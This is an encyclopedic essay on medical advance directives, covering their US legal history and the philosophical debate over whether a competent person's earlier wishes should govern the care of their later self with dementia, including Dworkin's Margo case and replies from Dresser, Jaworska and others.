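# Advance directives and the authority of a person's earlier self over their later self

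## What advance directives are and when they take effect

An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives now for a time when they can no longer make their own medical decisions. It can state which treatments they want or refuse, name somebody to decide for them, or both. Families and doctors consult these documents when a patient is in a coma, has had a severe stroke or has advanced dementia. Advance directives rest on the idea that an adult who may refuse an operation today should also be able to refuse one for next year, when they may be unable to speak for themselves. But a person can change a great deal between signing the document and needing it. Someone who dreaded dementia may live with it happily, and philosophers, judges and legislators disagree about whether the old instruction still has authority over them then. "Earlier self" and "later self" are convenient names for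 the person before and after such a change, and using them leaves open whether the two are different people.

The best-known kind of directive is the living will, in which a person says what treatment they want or refuse in stated conditions. A typical one, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, reads "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state" (in which a patient has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness). Someone who thinks of themselves as a fighter could instead use a living will to ask for life support whatever happens. The other kind appoints a health-care proxy to make medical decisions if the person loses capacity. American statutes tend to call the proxy an agent and the document a power of attorney for health care.

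Both kinds take effect only when their author loses decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A person can have capacity for one decision but not another. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for US states, people have capacity for a health-care decision if they can communicate it, with help if necessary, and understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint a proxy, they need only recognise the person and understand in general terms their relationship to that person. So a man who cannot follow the risks of two competing treatments may still be able to choose his daughter to weigh them for him.

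A person can also lose capacity and later regain it. In the commissioners' example, an acute infection makes a patient delirious. Once the infection subsides, the finding of incapacity lapses, and a doctor who still doubts the patient's capacity must examine them again. A person diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease is presumed to have capacity until a court, or a qualified professional who has examined them, finds that they cannot make the decision in question. A directive can therefore be in effect for one decision but not for another at the same time.

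A directive has almost no authority over someone who still has capacity. They can revoke it, rewrite it, or decide differently when the doctor asks. If a woman once wrote that she would never accept a ventilator but now lucidly agrees to one, she gets it. Some psychiatric directives are a partial exception, because people write them so that doctors will overrule their wishes in a crisis. The harder question of authority arises only for people who have lost capacity for the decision at hand, and laws differ on how far they can still revoke a directive.

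### How the documents came about

The term "living will" dates from 1969, when the lawyer Luis Kutner proposed such a document in a law journal article, *Due Process of Euthanasia*. No statute gave living wills any force at the time, but people signed them anyway. *Thoughts on Technology and Death* (Winslade, 1977) put the number at several hundred thousand, none of them legally valid.

The case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young New Jersey woman in a persistent vegetative state whom a respirator kept alive, moved legislators to act. Her father asked the courts for permission to disconnect the respirator, and in 1976 the state's supreme court agreed. California passed its Natural Death Act the same year, after nine amendments. It was the first American statute of its kind, and so narrow that Winslade suggested a more accurate title, the "Right to Refuse in Advance Useless Medical 'Treatment' in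 Certain Limited Circumstances Act". Two doctors had to certify that the patient's condition was terminal, and death had to be imminent whether or not treatment continued. The directive bound the doctor only if the patient had signed it, or signed it again, at least fourteen days after learning of the terminal diagnosis, and it expired after five years. If a healthy person signed one and then had a catastrophic accident, the doctor could be left with evidence of their wishes but no binding instruction.

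The U.S. Supreme Court took up the constitutional question in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). A car crash in January 1983 had left Nancy Cruzan, a Missouri woman, in a vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube, but the staff refused to do so without a court's approval. The main evidence of her wishes was a conversation with a housemate at twenty-five, when Cruzan said she would not want to go on living unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". Five of the nine justices held that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of what she wanted, and that its courts could find the conversation insufficient. They assumed, without deciding, that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse tube feeding.

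The case gave people a strong reason to put their wishes in writing. But a living will under Missouri's statute would not have helped Cruzan's parents, because the statute did not let people use one to refuse tube feeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Laws Concerning Advance Directives* (2016).

Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act later in 1990. It requires hospitals, nursing homes, hospices and home health agencies that take Medicare or Medicaid money to tell adult patients in writing about their rights, which the Act leaves to state law. These providers must also note any directive in the medical record, and must not discriminate against patients for having or lacking one.

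For some years the result was mostly form-filling. *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*, a review of the research, describes the older directives as hard to read, narrowly concerned with life-prolonging treatment and seldom used. Meanwhile, state legislatures were losing faith in the living will. *Death in the Legislature*, a law review article from the early years of the federal Act, traces their move towards proxies, who can respond to events nobody foresaw. Researchers and clinicians turned to advance care planning, which means discussing and recording a person's goals and wishes for future care on a continuing basis. In 2017 an international panel of more than fifty experts defined it as a "process that supports adults at any age or stage of health" in working out and sharing their values, goals and preferences.

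The 2023 model law belongs to this later phase, and its standard form has room for goals and values as well as particular treatments. Delaware adopted it in 2024 (BillSponsor, *Delaware Senate Bill 309*, 2024). Oklahoma enacted its own version in May 2026. According to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026), nobody in Oklahoma may withhold life-sustaining food and liquids unless the patient's directive specifically calls for it. A general statement of values would presumably not meet that requirement.

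Most Americans still have no directive of any kind, so if they become unable to make their own decisions, someone else has to decide without one. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports that 31% of 8,750 US adults surveyed in September 2025 had a directive, rising to 64% among people in their seventies. The overall figure is about double the 15% that *The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990*, a law review article, gives for 1985.

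### The orthodox order of decision

American law and much of medical ethics have a standard answer to how that person should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the orthodox view, and it ranks three methods:

1. Follow the patient's directive, if there is one that gives instructions about treatment.
2. Failing that, use substituted judgment: decide as the patient would have decided if they still had capacity, going by their past choices and values.
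3. If nobody knows enough about those, or the patient never had capacity, go by best interests: decide what is best for the patient, whatever they would have chosen.

Suppose a man in a persistent vegetative state develops pneumonia. If he wrote that he wanted no antibiotics in that condition, the doctors withhold them. If he left no written instructions but spent years telling his brother that he would hate to be kept alive like that, his brother can refuse the antibiotics on his behalf. If he has no family and nobody knows anything about him, the doctors have to ask what would be good for a patient in his state, usually by considering general factors such as comfort, freedom from pain and the chance of recovery.

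The ranking is based on patient autonomy. Doctors must defer to a competent patient who refuses treatment, even when the refusal is bad for the patient. On the orthodox view, losing capacity should not change this so long as somebody can follow or reconstruct the patient's own choice. Philosophers use the term precedent autonomy for the claim that a competent person's choice keeps its authority after they lose capacity. The first step, following an advance directive, relies directly on that claim. Substituted judgment relies on it less directly, since the patient may never have made the decision that the surrogate attributes to them.

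Not every court has accepted the whole ranking. In 1988, New York's highest court refused to let anyone exercise substituted judgment for a 77-year-old woman who had lost capacity after several strokes. It would act only on what she had clearly said she wanted, and it ordered a feeding tube over her family's objections. The 2023 model law also departs from the ranking, though less obviously. A proxy must follow the directive together with the patient's other known "goals, preferences, and wishes", and the Uniform Law Commission explains in its comments that these may include wishes the patient expresses after losing capacity. This gives the later self some say, but the provision does not establish which prevails if a present wish conflicts with a written instruction.

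### Why the order suits unconscious patients

Judges worked out much of this order in cases about permanently unconscious patients. Quinlan was in a vegetative state, as were an 83-year-old man whose respirator the New York courts considered in 1981 and a 31-year-old New Jersey woman whose family won the right in 1987 to stop her tube feeding. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed all three cases in its *Cruzan* opinion. In each case, the judges had to establish what the patient had said or would have said, and who could speak for them.

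Relying on a patient's past wishes makes sense when she will never be conscious again, because she has no new interests that could compete with her earlier ones. The dispute over Cruzan was bitter, but it was between her parents and the state of Missouri, and it was about proof of her wishes. Nobody had to weigh what she had wanted at twenty-five against what she wanted at thirty. The Missouri court did record that she grimaced, perhaps in response to pain. If she was in pain, she had one present interest, but it hardly favoured continuing treatment.

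Some of the early cases concerned conscious patients, for whom substituted judgment worked less well. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied it to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability, who had never been able to make such a decision. Four years later, New York's judges thought this approach unrealistic for a similar patient. In 1985 New Jersey's supreme court considered an elderly nursing-home resident with irreversible mental and physical ailments. It allowed the pain and satisfactions of such a patient's present life to count, but only when evidence of the patient's earlier wishes was incomplete or missing. If that evidence was clear, a surrogate could act on it alone.

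### The unconscious, the contented and the objecting patient

Advance directives become problematic when a patient loses decision-making capacity but remains conscious. For example, a woman who values her intellect above everything might write that she wants no life-prolonging treatment if illness or injury destroys it. How this instruction would affect her depends on what her later self is like.

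If a haemorrhage leaves her permanently unconscious, she no longer wants or enjoys anything, so following the instruction creates no conflict between her earlier and later self. Her relatives may still object, and a state may assert its own interest in preserving life, as Missouri did.

Suppose instead that she develops dementia and is content. She likes gardening and music and is fond of the people around her. She no longer cares about her intellect or objects to living like this. Then she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. She may have no opinion about antibiotics or be unable to form one. But her life seems to contain much that is good for her, and following the directive would probably end it. Her earlier autonomous choice therefore conflicts with her present welfare. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's much-debated example of Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's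 disease, is such a case.

Or she may object when told about the instruction, saying that she wants the medicine and does not want to die. She lacks capacity, so her words do not have the legal standing of a competent patient's decision, but they express a present will as well as a present interest. Under the 2023 model law, a second professional's opinion that a patient lacks capacity normally overrides the patient's objection to the first such opinion, but not when the patient is asking for life-sustaining treatment and others would use the finding to withhold it. A patient may also object by fighting off care that they once asked for in writing.

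Contentment and objection can both put the later self in conflict with the earlier one, but they call for different evidence and may deserve different answers. Other people have to infer a contented patient's interest in living from how she seems, whereas an objecting patient tells or shows them that she objects. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, since a woman who turns her head away from a spoon may be refusing food or may not be hungry. Still, someone could consistently hold that doctors should never override a patient's protest because of an old document, but should follow the document when the patient is merely content.

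## Dworkin's argument that an earlier autonomous choice still binds

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following a directive even when its author has become content with a life she once dreaded. Most later writers on the question also discuss his example, a patient named Margo.

Margo was a real person whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in an account published in 1991. She was 55 and had Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik had not expected someone in that condition to be happy, but he called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. *Losing persons*, a paper on the pastoral care of people with dementia, quotes a longer passage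 in which he wrote, "There is something graceful about the degeneration her mind is undergoing."

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added a hypothetical directive to Margo's case. He supposed that, while she still had capacity, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment. He thought that her doctors should let her die, although she plainly enjoys her life. In his view, following the directive respects her autonomy and also serves her best interests.

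### The argument

Dworkin (1986) defended precedent autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, seven years before his book discussed Margo. The book added an argument about welfare, which relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or not being bored. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about, whether or not one is there to experience it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a parent who cares that a child prospers and a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat.

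Put together, the reasoning about Margo runs as follows:

1. Autonomy protects a person's ability to shape their life by their own values, including how it ends.
2. Critical interests count for more than experiential interests in how well a person's life goes.
3. A critical interest survives after the person loses the ability to hold or understand it.
4. Margo can no longer form critical interests or make autonomous choices, so nothing has replaced the ones she had.
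5. Therefore her directive governs.

Premises 1 and 4 make up the argument from autonomy, and premises 2, 3 and 4 make up the argument from welfare. A critic can refute one argument without refuting the other. Both arguments presuppose that Margo is still the person who signed the document, and Dworkin conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if she were not.

### What autonomy protects

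Dworkin rejects the common view that we should respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, because people usually know their own interests best. This view, which he calls the evidentiary view, would give Margo's directive little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. He objects that we also respect choices that nobody thinks serve the chooser's interests. Many smokers believe smoking is bad for them on the whole, and we let them smoke. A patient may refuse treatment she knows she needs so that somebody else can have it.

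Dworkin instead defends the integrity view, which holds that autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping our life according to "some coherent and distinctive sense of character, conviction, and interest". Someone who writes a directive about dementia exercises that responsibility by deciding what sort of life she wants to have led.

On Dworkin's integrity view, a patient's right to decide depends on whether she can still run her life in general by a recognisable set of values. Doctors and courts instead ask whether she can make a particular decision. A woman with mild dementia may be unable to decide about a complicated operation but still meet Dworkin's test, because her choices are fairly stable and continuous with her old character. His argument therefore covers people with serious dementia, who in his view have lost this general ability altogether, but not every patient whose directive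 has taken legal effect.

One might still think that a right to autonomy is only a right to have one's present decisions respected. To show otherwise, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. He then varies the case:

- The man begs while lucid, because he finds that he wants to live. Doctors should give him the blood.
- An accident leaves him temporarily deranged, and he begs in that state. If they give him the blood he will recover and be appalled. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy.
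- The man begs while lucid, but everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Doctors should still give him the blood.

Dworkin uses the last case to show that the man's future regret does not explain the verdict about the deranged man, since regret is equally certain in both cases. He argues instead that a deranged man lacks the capacity to countermand his earlier decision. A past decision therefore stands unless the person who made it changed his mind while he was still in charge of his life.

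These cases are clever, but they don't settle Margo's. They establish that future regret is not enough on its own to justify withholding the blood. They leave open whether incapacity is enough on its own, because the deranged man is both incapable now and certain to regret the transfusion later. Margo is incapable but will never have such regret. Dworkin treats the man's later regret as mere evidence that he had not changed his mind while lucid, but a critic can treat it as part of the reason to withhold the blood. Carter does roughly this, agreeing with Dworkin about the delirious Witness but not about Margo, because delirium, unlike dementia, is temporary.

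Dworkin accepted that if a patient with serious dementia pleads for treatment that he once refused in a directive, his right to autonomy "unambiguously requires that his pleas now be denied". Doctors might be unable to refuse him, or might think it inhumane, but Dworkin held that treating him would violate his autonomy. He expected this conclusion to outrage many people, and a survey of 1,445 Americans suggests that he was right. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues described a generally happy person with Alzheimer's who wants treatment for a fatal illness but had earlier preferred not to have it. When the patient was a stranger, 78% of respondents favoured treatment, compared with 59% when respondents imagined themselves as the patient, having refused treatment in advance. People apparently care more about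 controlling their own future than about enforcing other people's attempts to control theirs.

Dworkin also limits the right to patients who actually made a past decision with their present circumstances in mind. It is not enough that a man was vigorous all his life and would probably have hated his present condition. This requirement rules out substituted judgment, the second step in the orthodox order, as a way of respecting precedent autonomy. The right therefore has no bearing on the care of the great majority of people with dementia, who never made such a decision.

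### Lives without a plan, and choices without settled values

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, a persistent critic of Dworkin, argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One of her reasons is that many people take life one day at a time and have no overall plan for their lives that their final years could spoil.

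Dworkin has a decent reply. The integrity view protects an ability without assuming that people use it consistently, and he wrote in 1986 that some people "will partly or largely waste it". Besides, a woman who goes to the trouble of refusing in advance to be treated if she develops dementia presumably cares how her life ends, even if other people do not.

Carter argues more forcefully that a change in values need not damage the integrity of a life. At eighteen Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Carter lost that conviction years ago, and nobody thinks the change damaged the integrity of Carter's life. If integrity only means that one can trace how a person's values evolved, then Margo's contentment is another development in her story and doesn't threaten her integrity. If it means keeping a fixed character, hardly anyone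 manages it, and it is doubtful that they should try. Carter gives the example of a white supremacist who abandons the ideology after seeing evidence against it and surely loses nothing of value.

Dworkin could fairly reply that Carter gave up music by thinking about it, whereas Margo gave up nothing in that way. But his argument then depends on whether anything Margo can do counts as revising her values.

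In a 2004 chapter replying to Dworkin, Seana Shiffrin argued that much of the point of autonomy is to exercise one's own will, that is, to control one's experiences by acting on one's own choices. A woman who pushes away her lunch and walks out to the garden has that control even if no settled conviction lies behind it, so Shiffrin would say that we should not be asking about values at all. As long as the woman can make choices, others have a reason to cater to what she wants now.

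The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender of Dworkin could grant that such control matters but insist that expressing one's values matters far more. This reply is plausible for choices about lunch and gardens, but much less plausible for a patient who begs for antibiotics, since she is trying to control whether she has any further experiences at all. Shiffrin's argument applies less strongly to a patient who is content but has no view about antibiotics, because refusing them on her behalf doesn't override a choice she has made.

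### Whether the old interests still count, and for how much

The argument from welfare begins with the claim that critical interests outrank experiential ones. This is somewhat plausible, since people endure much discomfort for the sake of a friendship or a project, and most would not trade either for a steady supply of pleasant experiences. Dresser replies that the line between the two kinds of interest is fuzzy. A man who has tended the same garden for forty years enjoys it and also thinks it worth doing, and he may be unable to say which matters more.

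Even a clear line between critical and experiential interests would not show that every critical interest outranks every experiential one. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes her unpublished argument about patients so impaired that they may no longer count as persons. Suppose a woman had a mild preference to die if she developed dementia, only because she did not want to complicate relations with relatives she did not much care for. It would be strange to let that preference override her present interest in staying alive. Jaworska also argues that even a serious wish to protect one's life story should sometimes give way, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

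Dworkin compared the end of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work. He could add that Margo has the right to decide how much a bad last scene matters. But then his argument from welfare would rely on her authority to decide, and so would depend on his argument from autonomy.

Dworkin next claims that critical interests survive after a person can no longer hold them. In 1986 Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so catering to a patient's former interests is pointless. Dworkin replies that this is true only of experiential interests. Nobody should buy a grown woman the dolls she enjoyed at six, but it makes sense to keep the sailor's boat in repair for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin thinks it can likewise be good for Margo to avoid the ending she dreaded, even though she no longer understands why she dreaded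 it.

*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins 2014) challenges this step with the case of Rupina, a patient who knew when she wrote her directive that some people with dementia are happy. She refused treatment anyway, simply because she disliked the thought of a demented final phase. Rupina now has Alzheimer's, enjoys her life most of the time and tells her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Philosophers who hold that a fulfilled desire can benefit someone who never feels the benefit usually have in mind a person who never learns that the desire was fulfilled, like the dead sailor. But Rupina will know that she is seriously ill and that nobody is treating her, and she will almost certainly be frightened. Dworkin has to say that leaving her untreated is still good for her on balance.

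Hawkins thinks Dworkin confuses whether a life makes a satisfying whole, as a poem might, with what would be good for the person living it. On Hawkins's view, the fact that something would make a life a more satisfying whole is never, by itself, a reason to do it for the person's benefit.

She also considers the suggestion that Rupina's earlier self has interests of its own, which carers must weigh against those of her later self. Her counterexample is Fariya, who longed for years to publish her poetry and then decided to become a critic instead. If a friend now published the old poems and wrecked her new career, that would harm Fariya, and the friend could not justify it by saying that her earlier self had wanted it. Dworkin can accept this verdict, because Fariya gave up her ambition while competent, whereas Rupina never gave up her earlier wish. But that difference does not show that fulfilling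 Rupina's wish would benefit her.

Hawkins's argument seems stronger on this point. It is hard to believe that a frightened woman is better off dying of a curable pneumonia because her life will then have a more fitting shape. But Hawkins says explicitly that her conclusion is only about well-being, and that respect for autonomy might still require doctors to follow the directive. If Hawkins is right, Margo's case is a conflict between what Margo chose and what is good for her now, as it first appeared to be.

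### Whether Margo can still value anything

Both of Dworkin's arguments depend on the premise that Margo cannot form new critical interests or make new autonomous choices. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts most of his framework but challenges this premise.

In *Life's Dominion* Dworkin describes autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. Jaworska points out that this conflates two abilities, having convictions and being able to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's often destroys the second while leaving some of the first. Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change* that one of Jaworska's patients did not know what day it was, could not retain anything new and got lost looking for the bathroom. Yet she wanted to volunteer as a research subject because she thought she should "help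 her fellow man".

According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. People who value something think they are right to value it, their sense of their own worth is tied to it, and its importance to them doesn't depend on how it feels. Wanting a biscuit has none of these features. For Jaworska, a patient who still values something keeps her authority over her own care, and if she can't work out how to act on her values, her surrogate should work that out for her.

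The law already allows such a division of labour when it lets a man who cannot weigh two treatments choose his daughter to weigh them for him. It is less clear whether this applies to Margo, because Firlik's description does not show whether she values her painting and her mystery novel or just likes them. Sergeant counts her as valuing them because she pursues them regularly, but that is a looser standard than Jaworska's.

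Dworkin could answer Jaworska by questioning whether the values a person expresses with dementia are "genuine". Carter observes that if someone announces a new set of values after taking a powerful hallucinogen, nobody would hold her to them afterwards, and dementia alters the mind too. The bioethicist Karin Jongsma similarly distinguishes between losing and choosing. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may choose to stop caring about running and care about something else instead. People with dementia do not choose what they forget, so Jongsma denies that the values that remain should take priority.

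Sergeant replies that competent people do not choose most of their values either. They get them from parents, schools and the people they happen to meet, and we respect those values because people affirm them. Sergeant's example is Carl, a teacher who refuses life-extending care in advance after watching his grandmother's dementia. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness, and with it his reason for refusing. When a doctor reminds him of the refusal, Carl says it no longer reflects what matters to him. Surely we should listen to Carl, even though he did not choose to forget.

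The example refutes the claim that an unchosen change of values can never have authority. But Carl can discuss his old refusal with a doctor and take it back, which Margo cannot. Sergeant recognises this difference and argues that the ability to value makes up for it. So the disagreement with Dworkin is over whether caring about something is enough for authority, or whether a person must also be able to see it as part of a life and act on it. Jaworska's patient makes the more demanding standard difficult to defend, because she volunteered for a moral reason and needed help only with the arrangements.

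### Davis on preferences about conflicts

The philosopher John K. Davis defends precedent autonomy differently. Doctors who follow a living will give the patient what she used to want, and Davis asks how that can respect her autonomy if she no longer wants it. He argues that this is puzzling only if we assume that respecting people always means respecting their current preferences, and he rejects that assumption. We can respect a wish long before or after someone has it, just as we can celebrate an event long after it happened.

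This does not settle which wish to respect when two conflict. Davis looks for a third preference about how to resolve the conflict. Suppose a woman writes: "If I have dementia and seem to want to live, follow this document and not what I say then." She has one preference against treatment and expects to have another in favour of it. She also has a preference about which should be followed. Davis calls this a resolution preference and holds that respecting her autonomy means following it.

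The same structure explains consent given afterwards. A delirious man resists an injection. Once recovered, he is glad the nurses gave it to him and thinks they were right to ignore his protests. His resolution preference comes late and favours his later wish because he regained competence over time. In dementia, competence declines, so the resolution preference comes early and favours the earlier wish.

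Davis's account usefully requires a directive to express a resolution preference. Margo's directive, as Dworkin imagines it, refuses treatment in the event of dementia, but it may express no view about what to do if she turns out to be happy. Rupina, who knew she might be happy and refused anyway, comes much closer to having a resolution preference. But people can abandon resolution preferences like any others. If a patient with dementia says that she does not care what she wrote, Davis has to explain why her earlier preference still decides her treatment. He could say that only a competent change of mind counts, but that is very close to Dworkin's fourth premise, and Jaworska's objection to that premise applies here too.

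### A patient who has stopped caring about independence

A case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreements. Ruth valued her independence above everything and wrote that she wanted nothing done to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's. She is now in the middle stages of the disease. Other people wash and dress her, and she does not mind. She still cares deeply about her daughter and thinks it important that they spend time together, although she is too confused to arrange a visit. She catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

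On Dworkin's view, the doctors should withhold them. Ruth can no longer run her life by her own values, so her last autonomous decision stands. Her love for her daughter does not obviously change this, even if it is a surviving critical interest, because she put independence first when she could still rank the two.

Dresser would have the doctors treat Ruth because she can still enjoy her life and take part in it. Jaworska would also have them treat her, but because Ruth values her daughter and has to be alive to be with her. The two could disagree about where to treat her. If a distant hospital would be more comfortable but would keep her daughter away, Jaworska's reasoning supports choosing the ward nearer home, while a carer who considered only Ruth's comfort might send her to the distant one.

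On Shiffrin's view, if Ruth asks for the tablets or takes them willingly when the nurse brings them, she is exercising her will and the nurse should give them to her. If she keeps spitting them out, her will seems to count against treatment, regardless of what she values or once wrote.

Carter would ask why Ruth refused treatment, because in Carter's view a surrogate should work out which preferences the patient would disown if she could reflect on them as she is now. Ruth's stated reason was the loss of her independence, which no longer troubles her, so the surrogate may set the refusal aside. If she had also refused resuscitation because it breaks ribs and seldom works on frail people, that refusal would stand, since nothing suggests that she has stopped minding pain. The method makes good use of the patient's reasons, but it favours the later self. Carter grants that if Ruth could reflect,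 she might start worrying about the shape of her life again, but tells the surrogate to ignore this possibility because she will never be able to reflect.

Davis would check whether the directive says which of Ruth's wishes should prevail if her earlier and later ones conflict. If she wrote only that she wanted no treatment in the event of Alzheimer's, he has no clear resolution preference to follow. Suppose instead she wrote that doctors should let her die even if she seemed happy and asked to live, and she is now asking to live because her daughter is coming on Sunday. Davis and Dworkin would then have to tell the doctors to withhold the antibiotics, while Dresser, Jaworska and Shiffrin would tell the doctors to give them.

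## Whether the later patient is the same person

Dworkin's arguments apply to Margo, the cheerful patient with Alzheimer's, only if she is still the woman who signed the directive. If dementia has replaced that woman with somebody else, the directive is one person's instruction to let another die. Whether this can happen depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

### Parfit's account of identity

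The British philosopher Derek Parfit developed the best-known modern version of the view that psychology makes someone the same person over time. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, sets it out in stages, beginning with direct psychological connections. These link an experience to a later memory of it, a desire to the later experience of its coming true, or a belief or character trait to the same belief or trait years later. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there can be many of these connections or few. Parfit calls it strong when the number of connections from one day to the next is at least half the number in nearly everyone's life, although nobody knows how to count them.

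Connectedness cannot be the same thing as identity. A woman of eighty may remember being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered being twenty, but she may now have no direct links to the girl of twenty. If identity required direct links, she would be the same person as the woman of fifty, who was the same person as the girl, but she would not be the same person as the girl. Parfit therefore relies on psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The woman of eighty is continuous with the girl because each day of her life connects strongly to the next. On the psychological account, this makes them the same person, provided nobody else is also continuous with the girl.

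Alzheimer's disease gradually reduces the number of links that hold from day to day. Continuity clearly holds in the early stages and clearly fails by the last ones, but for some of the time in between, McMahan explains, the account gives no definite answer to whether the original person still exists. Long before that period, a patient can lose nearly every link with the woman she was at fifty and still be continuous with her, as long as each day remains strongly linked to the day before.

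### Dresser's objection

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), Dresser used Parfit's work to challenge the authority of directives. She begins with a moderate claim. People revise their ideas of a life worth living as illness and other events change them, but once they lose capacity they can no longer put those revisions into their instructions. Her more radical claim is that the patient may be a different person. Its premises are roughly these:

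1. A patient is the same person as the author of a directive only if the two are psychologically continuous.
2. Severe dementia or brain damage can break that continuity.
3. The patient may therefore be a different person from the author.
4. Nobody has the authority to refuse life-saving treatment for a different person just by having written down a preference.
5. In such cases, therefore, the directive has no authority over the patient.

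According to Buford's *Descendants and Advance Directives* (2014), Buchanan called Dresser's argument the slavery argument and DeGrazia called it the someone-else problem. The argument applies equally to a directive that demands treatment. A man who once asked for every possible intervention may now find his treatment a torment, and Dresser's argument implies that the earlier man had no right to impose it on him.

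Dresser also discusses Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her from the promise, because the young man she made it to no longer exists. Dresser wonders why a promise to someone who no longer exists should bind her when it thwarts a strong interest of the husband she has now. The patient has more at stake than the husband, who stands to lose only land.

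Dresser describes Parfit as holding that identity itself comes in degrees, which conflates connectedness with continuity. The difference affects how many patients the objection covers. If the objection depends on a break in continuity, it covers only patients with very advanced dementia. McMahan suggests that continuity fails at roughly the point where a patient loses the capacities that make someone a person, such as self-awareness and reasoning. Margo, with her painting and her mystery novel, had probably not reached that point. If the objection depends instead on weak connectedness, it covers many more patients, but weak connectedness does not make anyone a different person, as the example of the woman of eighty shows.

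The conclusion is also hard to believe outside medicine. If the woman in the nursing home is a new person, she never owned the house that was sold to pay for her care, and the daughter who visits her is not her daughter. Dresser could accept that the law needs a simple rule for property and families but still insist on a different rule for decisions about life and death. She would then need to explain why a change of identity matters only for those decisions.

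### A right over whoever comes next

Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, replies that a break in continuity need not produce a new person. In his view, permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all, so doctors do not have to choose between the former person's wishes and a new person's life.

This seems right about nearly all real patients. McMahan also thinks the psychological account implies that the late-stage patient is a different individual, but he finds few if any real cases in which it implies that one person has replaced another in the same body. For that to happen, brain damage would have to erase someone's memories and transform their character while leaving their powers of reasoning and self-awareness intact.

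However, if the person who wrote the directive no longer exists, Buchanan still has to explain why her instructions should govern what happens to whoever is left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Dan Brock answered in a 1990 book that she has "something like a property right" over a successor who is not a person. People may decide in advance what happens to their corpse, and on this view they may do the same for a successor who lacks the capacities of a person. Buchanan and Brock accept that the right disappears if the successor is a person, because following the directive would then violate the successor's own rights.

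The comparison with a corpse is weak, because a corpse cannot feel fear or pleasure. According to the encyclopedia entry, extending such rights over conscious beings is controversial and needs further defence. Animal ownership is a weak precedent, because cruelty laws limit what owners may do, so owning a conscious being falls far short of a right to decide its fate. And where the law does let a farmer kill a healthy cow, few people would want to justify living wills by likening the patient to the cow. Buchanan and Brock could say that their right is narrower than ownership, closer to a right to be obeyed about one's own remains. But calling the patient "remains" assumes that her present life gives her no claim against the directive's author, which Dresser denies.

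### Surviving the change

Another reply is that the later patient is still the person who wrote the directive. *Advance Directives, Dementia, and the Someone Else Problem*, a chapter of DeGrazia's 2005 book on identity, describes Al, a retired physics teacher who plays chess and learns languages. Al suspects he has early Alzheimer's. After detailed discussions with his doctor, he writes a directive refusing life support once he can no longer remember most of his life, communicate effectively or manage most everyday tasks. He still wants food and fluids, but the refusal of life support should stand even if he seems contented, because he thinks a long dementia would spoil his life as a bad ending spoils a story.

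DeGrazia denies that we are essentially persons. On his view, being a person is like being an adult, in that each of us is one for much of our life but can exist without being one. Al could therefore lose the capacities of a person and still be Al, in which case his directive concerns his own future.

The encyclopedia entry points out a gap in this reply. Even if we are not essentially persons, the psychological account implies that a drastic enough psychological change ends one individual's existence and begins another's, and losing personhood looks like such a change. DeGrazia therefore has to reject the psychological account itself. McMahan rejects it for a good reason. Someone at the onset of dementia can sensibly dread pain in the final stages as pain that they themselves will feel, even though nothing psychological will then link them to the patient who feels it. McMahan concludes that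 an individual survives as long as enough of the same brain can still support consciousness. By that standard, every conscious patient with dementia is the same individual who signed the directive.

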